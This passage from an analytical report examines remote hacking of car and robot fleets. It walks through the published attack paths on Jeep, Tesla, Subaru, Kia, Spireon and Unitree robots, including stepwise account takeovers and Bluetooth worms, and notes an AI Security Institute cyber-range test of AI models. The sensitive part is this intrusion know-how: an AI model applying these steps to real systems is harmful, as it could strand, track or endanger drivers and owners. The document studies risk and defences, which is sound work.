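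The same groups answered that objection a year later. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took over a car through a mechanic's diagnostic tool, a doctored CD, Bluetooth and the mobile network. Koscher later described the result as complete control of everything except the steering, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*.

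Two of their results matter for whole fleets. They took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both respond at once to a single command, which for safety only sounded a chime. They also wrote a program that spread by itself from one mechanic's tool to the next, and each infected tool could infect the cars connected to it.

The study didn't name the car, but the University of Washington's computer science department later identified the maker as General Motors and noted that a fix took five years (UW CSE, 2015). GM began sending the fix to millions of cars in November 2014, over the same mobile connection that the researchers had exploited, according to a Wired article quoted in emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA*.

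### How the Jeep's radio led to its brakes

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive began with wired attacks. In 2013 they could jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape from laptops plugged into the cars, according to GBH's *NHTSA Investigating Chrysler Recall* (2015). Toyota responded that it focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car.

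The pair then compared the designs of many models. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three that combined many wireless connections, a simple internal network and features such as automatic parking. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, describe a path with four stages:

1. Mobile network: Sprint, the operator that connected the Jeeps, let any device on its network contact any other, anywhere in the United States.
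2. Radio: the Jeep's touchscreen radio accepted commands from those devices without checking who sent them. This gave the researchers control of the radio's main computer, which could change the music or read the car's location but couldn't send messages on the CAN bus.
3. Second chip: another chip in the radio could send CAN messages. The main computer could replace this chip's software, and the chip didn't check for a signature.
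4. Internal network: the radio had connections to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, so the altered chip could reach the computers for the brakes and steering.

The driver didn't have to click on anything or make any mistake. A signature check on the second chip would have blocked the third stage, and a separate network for brakes and steering would have made the fourth much harder.

Automatic parking mattered because it requires the power steering to accept commands over the car's internal network, and an intruder can imitate those commands. A car whose steering responds only to the wheel has no such commands.

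### Which functions they controlled, and at what speed

According to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice by the FBI and NHTSA, the researchers could control the door locks, turn signals, tachometer, radio, heating and navigation at any speed. They could shut down the engine, disable the brakes or steer only at about 5 to 10 mph.

This speed limit existed because the more dangerous actions depended on diagnostic commands meant for mechanics, which most of the car's computers reject at higher speeds. The Jeep also handled contradictory messages better than the Prius had. When its brake computer received both genuine and false messages about an imminent collision, it switched off automatic braking instead of acting on the false ones.

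In the best-known demonstration, the Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep at 70 mph while Miller and Valasek interfered with it from miles away. They cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The brakes presumably failed at low speed, given the limits above, but losing power on a highway is also dangerous. In 2016 the pair got around the low-speed restriction and turned the wheel of a fast-moving Jeep, using a laptop plugged into the car instead of a remote connection.

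The Jeep used computer steering mainly for parking, so it could reject such commands at 60 mph. That limit would protect a robotaxi much less, because a driverless car steers by computer at every speed. An intruder who controlled its driving computer would send commands through the channel the car normally uses.

### Hundreds of thousands of reachable vehicles

To estimate how many vehicles had the flaw, Valasek and Miller borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologist marks one catch, releases it, and checks how many marked fish turn up in the next. Few repeats mean a large population. One search of Sprint's network found about 2,700 vehicles, and only 21 of the sightings were repeats. Their version of the formula squares the number of vehicles and divides by the number of repeats minus two:

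2,694² / 19 ≈ 382,000

With the margin of error, this gave a range of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. They warned that their search didn't quite fit the method's assumptions. The recall eventually covered 1,416,903 vehicles, at least three times their estimate, which they conceded had been a bit low.

They also noted that a worm could exploit the flaw, with each infected vehicle searching for others and infecting them. They asked readers not to write one, and nobody is known to have done so.

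Even a successful worm would not have crashed all 382,000 vehicles. If each were driven for an hour a day, about 16,000 would be moving at an average moment, and the brake attack would work only on the slowest of them. Starting the attack on several thousand cars in city traffic in the same minute might still have caused many collisions, but no one has tested anything like that.

### How the network operator and the carmaker closed the flaw

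The carmaker, FCA US, had known about part of the problem for some time. According to its *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), an outside firm's security test found the open connection in January 2014, and the radio's supplier immediately began work on improvements. Miller and Valasek reported the connection again that October and added in May 2015 that it was reachable over the mobile network. FCA US released a fix on 16 July 2015. Owners had to install it from a USB drive or have a dealer do it.

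Wired published its story on 21 July. Sprint then blocked the connection within its network, on 22, 23 or 24 July depending on the account. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) announced the recall on 24 July and noted that the block required no action from customers or dealers.

According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), attackers within about 30 metres of a car still posed some risk, but only to the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot. FCA US dealt with this risk through the recall, posting USB drives to owners, but progress was slow. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38% of the vehicles as remedied by late October 2015, 68% by the end of January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017.

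The block protected every car from long-range attack within days because they all depended on one operator. This is good evidence for the fourth step of the containment argument, that the operator corrects faults before they do much harm. But the correction came after researchers had been warning the company for nine months. A hostile group would have given no warning, and Sprint might have learned of the flaw only once cars were malfunctioning.

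### Tencent's attacks on Tesla, 2016 to 2018

Tesla's cars already had a gateway, a computer between the internal networks that passes on only approved messages. In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, entered a Model S through the car's web browser, replaced the gateway's software and applied the brakes from 12 miles away while the car was moving. Tesla said the attack required the driver to use the browser while connected to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot.

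Tesla sent out an over-the-air fix within ten days and began requiring signatures on the software for its cars' internal computers. In 2017 Keen Lab bypassed the new signature check and took over a Model X, and Tesla fixed that too.

At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, the team described how it had reached three of a Tesla's computers: the gateway, the one for doors and lights, and the one that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A year later it showed that it could steer a Tesla with a game controller through the Autopilot computer. The driver-assistance computer is the closest thing in a private car to a robotaxi's driving system, so this work is more relevant to driverless fleets than the attack on the Jeep's radio.

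### Gateways, regulations and new tests

NHTSA's follow-up to the Jeep recall produced some evidence that separating a car's networks helps protect it from hacking. Harman, which made the Jeep's radio, also supplied other carmakers, so the agency checked whether their cars had the same flaw. It found no reason to think they did, according to Claims Journal's *Feds Say No Risk of Hacking in Non-Jeep Radios* (2016). Audi and Bentley, two of those carmakers, had several layers of security and divided their cars' internal networks into separate parts, CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reported.

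Such precautions have since become part of formal engineering practice. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is an international standard for managing cybersecurity from a car's design to its disposal. UN Regulation 155 makes comparable work a legal requirement for selling cars in the EU and many other markets. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must analyse the risks to each vehicle type, test its defences, monitor cars on the road for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

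The EU has applied Regulation 155 to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there rather than redesign an old model to comply. The United States has no equivalent requirement.

Newer cars still have serious flaws. At Black Hat Asia in April 2025, the security firm PCAutomotive showed that it could turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet, even while the car was moving. The attacker first had to be close enough to the car to break into its systems over Bluetooth.

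WardsAuto reported on a test of a new electric car shortly before series production. Two researchers at PlaxidityX, which sells car security, needed eight working days to get from the car's Wi-Fi to its safety-critical functions. They disrupted the car completely while it was moving, and it needed a full battery reset afterwards. PlaxidityX has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the attack used Wi-Fi, which has a short range. The test was part of the ISO/SAE 21434 process, which in this case found the flaws before customers had the car.

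One of the researchers, Omer Ziv, thinks carmakers and suppliers focus too much on passing regulatory checks of single components, and so miss flaws that appear only in the whole vehicle. Checkoway and colleagues had found much the same in 2011. Nearly all the flaws they identified were at the boundaries between code written by different companies, and carmakers often couldn't inspect their suppliers' code.

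Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo, pays hackers for previously unknown flaws. They found 49 in January 2025 and 76 in January 2026. Most were in chargers and in entertainment systems tested on a bench, and the one successful attack on a Tesla in 2026 began with a USB device. These results show that experts can still easily find flaws in car electronics, but taking over the radio was only Miller and Valasek's first step toward controlling the moving Jeep remotely.

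### Has anyone done this maliciously?

No malicious remote takeover of a moving car appears to have been documented. Checkoway and colleagues knew of none in 2011. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the Jeep recall in July 2015, it recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration. Claims Journal reported that the agency later examined 30 consumer complaints and could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems.

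These official checks are about a decade old and concern one carmaker's radios, so they are weak evidence about cars sold since. Investigators might also mistake a single hacked car for an ordinary brake failure unless they had useful logs, though thousands of hacked cars would be much harder to miss. Regulation 155 now requires carmakers to be able to analyse attempted attacks.

Lack of motive may explain the absence of such attacks better than lack of ability. Checkoway and colleagues thought theft and eavesdropping more plausible than mass sabotage, which they called "highly speculative". They built working attacks for both, including a theft in which the car unlocked itself and started for an accomplice. Criminals who can make money that way have a reason to keep their access secret, but this doesn't rule out sabotage by a hostile state or an extortionist.

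### Does it still take experts months?

The main argument that such attacks can be contained is that they are slow and difficult. FCA US made this argument in its recall filing, saying the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. Fortune (2015) reported that Miller and Valasek had spent a year on it, and they had years of experience with other cars. But the need for physical access is a weak obstacle, because attackers can study a car of their own. The researchers' Jeep came from a dealer, according to the FBI notice.

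| Car attacked | Way in | Researchers' effort | Time until a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors sedan, 2011 | Mobile network and others | Not published | About 5 years |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Mobile network | Two people, about a year | 9 months from their first report |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Web browser | Several months | 10 days |
| PlaxidityX's electric car | Wi-Fi | Two people, 8 working days | Not published |

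An attack that works on one car works on nearly every car with the same software. Two people working full time for a year put in about 4,000 hours, or less than 40 seconds for each of the 382,000 vehicles in the Jeep estimate. A robotaxi fleet is even more uniform, and an attacker who wants to stop a city's traffic would have reason to spend a year on it.

Only some of the work of hacking one model carries over to another. The Jeep's radio flaw affected 12 vehicle lines, from the Dodge Viper to Ram pickups, but Miller and Valasek worked out the brake and steering commands only for the Cherokee. They had earlier spent a year finding such commands for the Ford and the Toyota. Disabling the brakes on all 12 lines would have taken more work, but tracking the cars or turning up their radios would have taken little extra.

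AI systems could shorten much of this work, because long stretches of it consisted of reading compiled software without the original source code, which can be done without a car. Other parts need hardware. Checkoway and colleagues ruined several CD players while developing one attack and had to buy spare parts. None of the accounts of car attacks cited here mentions a flaw that an AI system found.

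The best recent evidence of AI's hacking ability comes from tests on simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest such network in every completed run, without human help. It put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. It also reported that the models' safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute did not test vehicles, whose unusual chips and internal networks may be harder for an AI system to work with.

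Carmakers can use the same tools to find flaws before a car goes on sale, and those that send updates over the air can fix them in days. Older cars are the bigger problem. Ziv told WardsAuto that new cars contain technology up to five years old and stay in use for another 10 to 15, which gives hackers about 20 years to study it. A car designed in 2020 to withstand a skilled team working for a year may face far cheaper AI attackers in 2035. The institute's result applies more directly to the carmakers' own servers, which are company networks and can send commands to cars without anyone breaking into the cars first.

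## Carmakers' servers: commanding many cars from one account

When a car owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the request goes to the carmaker's server, which checks the owner's account and sends a command to the car. The car obeys because the command came from that server. An intruder who can make the server send the command doesn't need to find a way in through the radio or work out how each model's internal computers communicate, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep. The same kind of request works on every model the server handles. Checking signatures in the car won't stop the attack, because the server's command is genuine.

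*Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports on research that traced more than a third of the software flaws in connected cars to outside apps, websites and cloud services. Flaws elsewhere may be more common, but a server flaw usually reaches many more cars.

The fifth step of the containment argument is that no outsider can command many machines at once. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has repeatedly shown that outsiders could do so, at least for some commands.

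### One Subaru employee's account

The security researcher Sam Curry bought a 2023 Subaru Impreza for a family member in exchange for permission to hack it. In November 2024, Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, tried. The customer app turned out to be well protected, so they looked for websites that Subaru's own staff used, since staff accounts can usually do more than customers' accounts. They found the login page for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service, which has nothing to do with the satellite network. Curry, in *Hacking Subaru*, describes how they got in:

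1. Code that anyone could download from the site contained a function for resetting an employee's password. It didn't require any confirmation from the employee.
2. They found names of Subaru engineers on LinkedIn and worked out the company's format for email addresses. Another function on the site revealed whether an address belonged to a real account, and their fourth guess did.
3. They reset that employee's password and logged in.
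4. The site then showed a prompt for a second proof of identity, but this was only a layer drawn over the page in their own browser. They deleted the layer, and the site worked normally.

That one account gave them access to essentially every Subaru with the service in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could look up a car by its number plate, or by the owner's email address, phone number, or surname and ZIP code. They could then locate it, lock or unlock it, and start or stop its engine. They could also read the owner's home address, emergency contacts and PIN, and the car's location history for the past year, accurate to within five metres. For the Impreza, that history contained about 1,600 positions.

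To check that nothing would block a real takeover, they asked a friend for her Subaru's number plate. They added themselves to her car as authorised users, waited a few minutes and unlocked it. She received no message about either step.

Curry reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November. Subaru replied the next morning and had fixed the flaw by 4 pm. According to Curry, nobody exploited it maliciously, though confirming that would require Subaru's logs.

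Sixteen hours is quick for a large company, but Curry and Shah needed only about ten seconds to take over a Subaru from its number plate. At that rate, one person working without a break could have taken over about 5,800 cars before the fix, and a program sending many requests at once could have taken over far more unless Subaru's servers limited the requests. Subaru started work on the fix only because someone had told it about the flaw.

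Curry thought the break-in would be familiar to most security specialists, and was more struck by how much employees could do with their accounts. An 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a driver in California without raising any alarm, because that was part of the job. Even with the password reset fixed, someone who bribed an employee or stole a password could still have had much the same power. Subaru could reduce that power by capping how many cars one account can command in an hour, or by notifying owners whenever someone new gains access to their car.

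### Other carmakers, and the companies behind them

The Subaru break-in followed a much wider search in 2022. It began when Curry and some friends tampered with an electric scooter app at the University of Maryland and accidentally set off the horns and headlights of every scooter on campus for 15 minutes. They then spent several months testing carmakers' systems. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, Curry's 2023 survey, lists flaws at well over a dozen brands. The researchers could unlock the doors and start the engines of connected cars from Kia, Honda and Nissan if they knew the vehicle identification number, which is usually visible through the windscreen. For Hyundai, they needed the owner's email address.

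Their largest find was at Spireon, an American company that makes tracking devices for vehicle fleets, car dealers and lenders. On an old login page, the researchers typed an administrator's username followed by a few characters that made the database skip the password check. This gave them control of an estimated 15.5 million devices, most of them in vehicles. Some of the devices could stop a vehicle from starting. The researchers could also change which server a device downloaded its software from, so an attacker could have installed a malicious version.

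Spireon's customers included police forces and ambulance services. As a test, the researchers sent themselves an invitation to help manage a US police department's account. Immobilising many vehicles at once could kill people even if every vehicle were parked, because a patient could die if an ambulance won't start.

In June 2024 the researchers examined Kia again and found that anyone could register on its website for dealers by copying the request that creates an ordinary owner's account, according to Curry's *Hacking Kia*. The researchers could then look up a car's owner, reduce that owner's rights and give themselves access to the car. They built a tool that did all this from a number plate in about 30 seconds, whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected service. Curry wrote that it worked on nearly any Kia made after 2013, but the accompanying table shows that on many models from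 2018 to 2020 the researchers could only locate the car or do nothing.

Kia took much longer than Subaru to fix the problem. It confirmed a fix 64 days after the report, and the researchers sent four reminders in the meantime.

*Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes the most recent case, in which the researchers took control of the servers that handled customer logins for two carmakers they agreed not to name. They could log in as any customer on those servers and use whatever the owner's app offered, including the door locks and remote engine start. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report and changed the exposed passwords. The servers had customers in several regions, but the researchers tested the full attack only on American cars.

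The companies had filters on these servers that blocked requests to the sensitive parts of the system, and the researchers spent days disguising web addresses until some got through. But Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, reported that the system behind the filters had a default administrator password. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, reported that administrator credentials for a test server on one maker's Australian systems were in code that anybody could download. Shah and Curry spent about two weeks studying that maker's login system, while the Jeep hack took a year.

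The same attack worked on both companies because they used the same login software, ForgeRock, with nearly identical settings. This weakens the case for variety as a defence. Two robotaxi companies with unrelated driving systems may still share a login supplier, a cloud provider or a mobile network, and an intruder needs only one of these to affect both fleets.

Cars can also be vulnerable together because they share a secret, even without a shared server. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* describes an anti-theft device that car dealers, mostly in Southern California, have installed since 2017. It reports that every device used the same secret key, so cracking it once gave access to at least 2.2 million cars. An attacker could unlock the doors or keep the engine from starting, but couldn't stop a car already running.

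The device communicates by Bluetooth, so a thief has to be within about five yards of the car. Thieves can use the flaw to steal cars one by one, but it is nearly useless for disabling thousands at once. It is also harder to fix than a flaw in a server. The manufacturer, Acrisure, released a patch on 20 July 2026, but each owner has to install it with an app. Many owners don't know they have the device, which stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it.

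| Case | Way in | Vehicles within reach | Strongest command | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spireon, 2022 | Old login page | About 15.5 million devices | Block the starter, replace device software | Not published |
| Kia, 2024 | Website for dealers | Many models since 2013 | Start or stop the engine | Up to 64 days |
| Subaru, 2024 | Website for employees | Connected cars in three countries | Start or stop the engine | 16 hours |
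| Two unnamed carmakers, 2026 | Login servers | Connected cars in several regions | Start or stop the engine | About 2 hours |
| Anti-theft device, 2026 | Bluetooth, within five yards | At least 2.2 million | Block the starter | Owners must install a patch |

### From unlocking a car to controlling it on the road

None of the attacks in the table gave anyone control of the steering or brakes. The "stop" command in an owner's app normally turns off an engine that was started remotely, and does not halt a car in traffic. An attacker could use these commands to rob, stalk or strand many people, but not to cause crashes directly.

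Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Modern vehicle cybersecurity trends* (2025) explains why it is often fairly easy for an attacker to block an engine from starting but still difficult to interfere with a car at speed. Carmakers deliberately connect door locks and engine start to their servers because owners want to control these from a phone. After the Jeep hack, most carmakers put a gateway between a car's wireless parts and its critical systems.

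The main way past this separation is a software update, and one security audit came close to getting past it that way. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes the audit, which the security company carried out on a carmaker it didn't name. Its researchers started with a wiki that one of the carmaker's contractors had left open to the internet. A previously unknown flaw in the wiki software gave them a list of users and scrambled passwords, some weak enough to guess. One guessed password let them into the contractor's task and bug tracker, where they found more passwords and details of the carmaker's servers.

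A badly configured firewall then let them reach the carmaker's internal servers, where one of the stolen passwords worked. On those servers they found another contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the system that communicates with the cars. That system had a command for updating the wireless unit in each car, and they used it to send altered software. From the wireless unit they could reach the car's internal network, and through it the engine and transmission. Kaspersky said an attacker could have switched off the engine or forced a gear change in any of the maker's connected cars while someone was driving it.

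This is much more serious than unlocking doors, because if thousands of cars lost power on motorways in the same minute, some would almost certainly crash. But the evidence is thinner than for Subaru or Kia, since Kaspersky gave no number of vehicles and didn't mention steering or brakes. It said only that attackers could cause these effects in a moving car, so its researchers may never have tested them on the road. Kaspersky also sells security products for cars. Still, the steps are believable, since weak passwords and exposed contractor websites are common in every industry. A signature check in the wireless unit should have blocked the last step.

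This separation protects robotaxis much less than private cars, because an intruder in the dispatch system could redirect them without altering any software. In Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Security researchers are the main factor motivating automakers* (2025), Kaspersky researcher Sergey Anufrienko asked what would happen if someone sent all autonomous vehicles to an airport, for example, and called the idea potentially feasible. Neither Anufrienko nor a colleague in the same interview knew of any real attack on a car's safety functions.

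### Mass commands outside the laboratory

People have misused this kind of access on a small scale. In early 2010, drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. All had bought their cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that had fitted them with a device for disabling the cars of customers who fell behind on payments. Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off and accused him of using a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars, according to Carlton (2010), *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*. Some owners had to call tow trucks and missed work.

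The dealership had closed the man's own account when he left. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a Wired report that the intruder first looked up particular customers by name, then found the full list of 1,100 and began going through it alphabetically. So a single ordinary account could reach every car, and nothing in the system seems to have flagged an account that was disabling them in alphabetical order. Subaru's staff accounts had the same basic weakness 14 years later.

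The case closest to a robotaxi attack happened in Moscow on 1 September 2022. Someone placed many false orders through Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, sending the drivers to the same area around Kutuzovsky Prospekt. Newsweek reported that Yandex confirmed the attack and said several dozen drivers had received the orders. The drivers spent about 40 minutes in traffic jams, according to a company statement in TaxiPoint. TaxiPoint's own headline gave the number of taxis as hundreds. Yandex had a reason to play the attack down, but nobody seems to have published better evidence for the higher figure.

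The attacker in Moscow caused the jam without touching any of the cars, because the drivers went where the app sent them, as usual. Once they saw the jam, they could abandon the order and turn round. Robotaxis would probably keep arriving until someone at the company noticed, unless the dispatch software limited how many cars could head for one street. Such a limit would be cheap to add, and would also be useful on ordinary days after a concert or football match.

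In the third case, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia reported in late November and early December 2025 that their cars wouldn't start, or shut down soon after starting. The number of cars comes from press reports. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, traced the problem to the factory-fitted satellite alarm, which had lost its connection and locked the engine. Mechanics got some cars running again by resetting or disconnecting the alarm. Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022. This may not have been an attack. Rolf didn't rule out deliberate interference, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

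If the cause was a lost signal, the cars immobilised themselves without anyone sending a command. An alarm that treats a lost signal as a sign of theft makes sense for one stolen car, but when the service fails, it disables every car that depends on it. The Apollo Go cars in Wuhan may have stopped for a similar reason.

None of the three incidents caused a known injury. Criminals have had little reason to try anything bigger with private cars, because the owners might not pay a ransom and endangering lives brings long prison sentences. Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks taxi companies and other fleet owners are more tempting targets. One company could pay a ransom for all its vehicles, which often carry identical tracking equipment that is less secure than what the carmaker installed.

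### When the maker itself is the suspect

A carmaker can secure its servers against outsiders and still have the power to disable its own cars. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested how much control manufacturers had over its buses. It took two electric buses underground, where outside signals couldn't interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

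Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this included access to the battery and power supply controls. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. VDL couldn't send updates to its bus. The cameras on the Yutong bus weren't connected to the internet, so they couldn't send pictures to China.

Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever misused its access, and it warned that buses could be stopped remotely, not that they could be steered from abroad. Yutong said it complied with local laws, stored its European data in encrypted form in Frankfurt, and used the data only to maintain and improve its vehicles. These assurances address spying more than remote shutdown. Ruter said it would set stricter security requirements for new buses and look for ways to inspect updates before they reached a vehicle.

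Movia, a Danish transport company that also runs Yutong buses, argued that the problem wasn't specifically Chinese, since any vehicle with this sort of electronics could have it. That is technically right. Tesla and Jeep have both disabled functions in their customers' cars with a faulty update, and could presumably do it on purpose. But carmakers differ in how likely a government is to order this, and testing a bus can't measure that.

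The US government judged the likelihood high enough to act on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian hardware and software that link passenger cars to the outside world, and against automated driving software from the two countries. The department reasoned that Chinese and Russian law can force companies to cooperate with their governments, and that these systems would let a hostile state collect data or control cars remotely. When the department proposed the rule, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described an extreme case in which an adversary shut down or took control of all its vehicles in the United States at once.

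The department didn't need to show that anyone had done this. It acted while very few Chinese cars were on American roads, so the rule cost most carmakers fairly little. Their main lobby group in the United States, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that American cars contained very little Chinese connectivity technology, but asked for more time to replace it. But Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese ownership, told the department that the proposal would effectively bar it from selling cars in the United States, even those it built in South Carolina. The Chinese government called the restrictions an abuse of national security.

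The rule took effect in March 2025. Its software ban begins with model year 2027, whose cars started reaching dealers in 2026, and its hardware ban begins with model year 2030. The rule would not have prevented the break-ins at Subaru or Kia, because neither company is Chinese or Russian. It targets makers that misuse their own access, which better passwords and signed updates can't prevent. It also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as the full-size city bus that Ruter tested.

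## Robots that can infect or command one another

The researchers who broke into Subaru's and Kia's systems commanded cars through a central server. Some robot makers' servers have had the same weakness. Several robots have also had Bluetooth flaws that could let one hacked robot take over another nearby.

The best-documented cases involve Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. Since September 2025, three separate groups of researchers have published ways to take over its robots. In each case, one part of the system acted on a message without checking whether the sender had the right to send it.

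### UniPwn: one key for several models

A new robot needs the name and password of its owner's Wi-Fi network, which Unitree's robots receive from a phone over Bluetooth. The robot should check that the phone's owner is authorized to set it up and that the data it receives is a network name and password.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on Unitree's robots, on 20 September 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it worked on the G1 and H1 humanoids and on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. The robots accepted any device that used the right encryption key, but Unitree had built the same key into every robot, and Makris had posted it online in July. The robots also did not properly check what was entered in the Wi-Fi setup field, so an attacker could use that field to gain full control of the robot's computer.

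A Unitree humanoid and a Unitree robot dog had the same flaw because they share code. The firmware, or built-in software, on all Unitree models descends from one codebase, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, NVD (2025). Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports a similar problem with the G1's configuration files, which one key can decrypt on every G1.

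Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only restarts the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could also install a hidden program that blocks new firmware. Unitree might then be unable to repair the robot with an over-the-air update.

The two researchers had first written to Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, so the researchers published before there was a fix. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. But in May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described how the video maker Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. At least one robot therefore still had this flaw or a very similar one eight months later.

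The Swiss university ZHAW said that UniPwn didn't affect its G1 robot because its lab doesn't use Bluetooth, but that the situation would be very different for a robot in someone's home.

### The congress talk: control from anywhere

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented several more ways to take over Unitree's robots. The most serious let an attacker take over the robots remotely through a flaw in the cloud service that manages them. According to the conference programme, this worked on any Unitree robot connected to the internet. On the page for the recording, Qu and colleagues claimed it only for the G1, which is the safer reading.

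Unitree had a similar problem earlier with its Go1 robot dog, an older model that relied on another company's cloud service for remote access. Unitree acknowledged that hackers had obtained the service's management key and used it to change programs on users' machines. It said its newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

The three speakers, who work with the security company Darknavy, also examined the G1's handheld remote control. Its radio link had no encryption and only a very weak check on the sender, so they could steer a G1 that wasn't theirs. heise's *39C3* reported that Unitree told them it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware. Robots already sold will presumably keep it.

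heise also repeated the speakers' figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold. This is hard to reconcile with other counts, which put Unitree's humanoid shipments for the whole of 2025 in the thousands. The speakers may have included robot dogs.

### UniBLEed: a key the server gave to anyone

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme studied the G1 in 2026. By then each robot had its own key, a much better design than a single shared key.

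The robot would still send a nearby device an encrypted copy of its key on request, but only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt that copy. The service checked that the decryption request came from someone with a Unitree account, which is free. It did not check whether that account owned the robot, so anyone with an account could get the key.

With the key, Laflamme could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions, and another flaw in those functions gave him full control of the computer that moves the robot. He published the attack on 27 August 2026 and called it UniBLEed. Paganini (2026) reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme had spent about three months on the G1.

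Unitree responded much better than it had the year before. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him at least $5,000. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the flaws in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme later said that Unitree had released a version with the fixes on 1 September, but that he hadn't tested it (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026).

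It is also unclear how many robots had the flaws. Laflamme said the attack worked on any G1 in Bluetooth range, but The Hacker News confirmed it only for the G1 EDU, the education version. Researchers keep finding new flaws in other models. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical flaw in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

### What "wormable" has been shown to mean

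The people who discovered UniPwn and UniBLEed each called their attack wormable, because a hacked robot could take over other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on two G1s in one room, which isn't enough to establish that the attack would keep spreading "indefinitely", as Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) described it.

The one other demonstration of this kind took place at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai. OODA Loop reported that a hacked robot there used short-range radio to infect a second robot that wasn't connected to any network. So disconnecting a robot from the internet protects it from attacks through the cloud, but a hacked robot nearby may still be able to infect it.

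Nobody has reported an outbreak, though a worm that only spied on people could go unnoticed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry on UniPwn in a public register of software flaws, lists only a proof of concept and rates the attack as not automatable. The rating probably reflects that someone must first get close to a robot, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the description of UniPwn as "wormable".

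How far a Bluetooth worm could spread depends mostly on where the robots are. Suppose there are 5,000 robots of one vulnerable model, of which 4,000 are each alone in their building and the other 1,000 are in 100 groups of ten. If a worm starts in a random robot and infects every other robot in its group, it infects an average of 2.8 robots, including the first, and never more than ten. A flaw in the maker's cloud could give an attacker control of all the robots that are switched on and connected, up to the full 5,000.

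But robots can travel between groups. If each of the 100 groups sent one robot to the same trade fair and one of these was infected, the worm could reach all 100 at the fair and then spread to all 1,000 robots when those 100 went home. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 brought together 2,056 robots from 16 countries, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). They presumably ran many kinds of software, so a worm written for one model would have infected only some of them.

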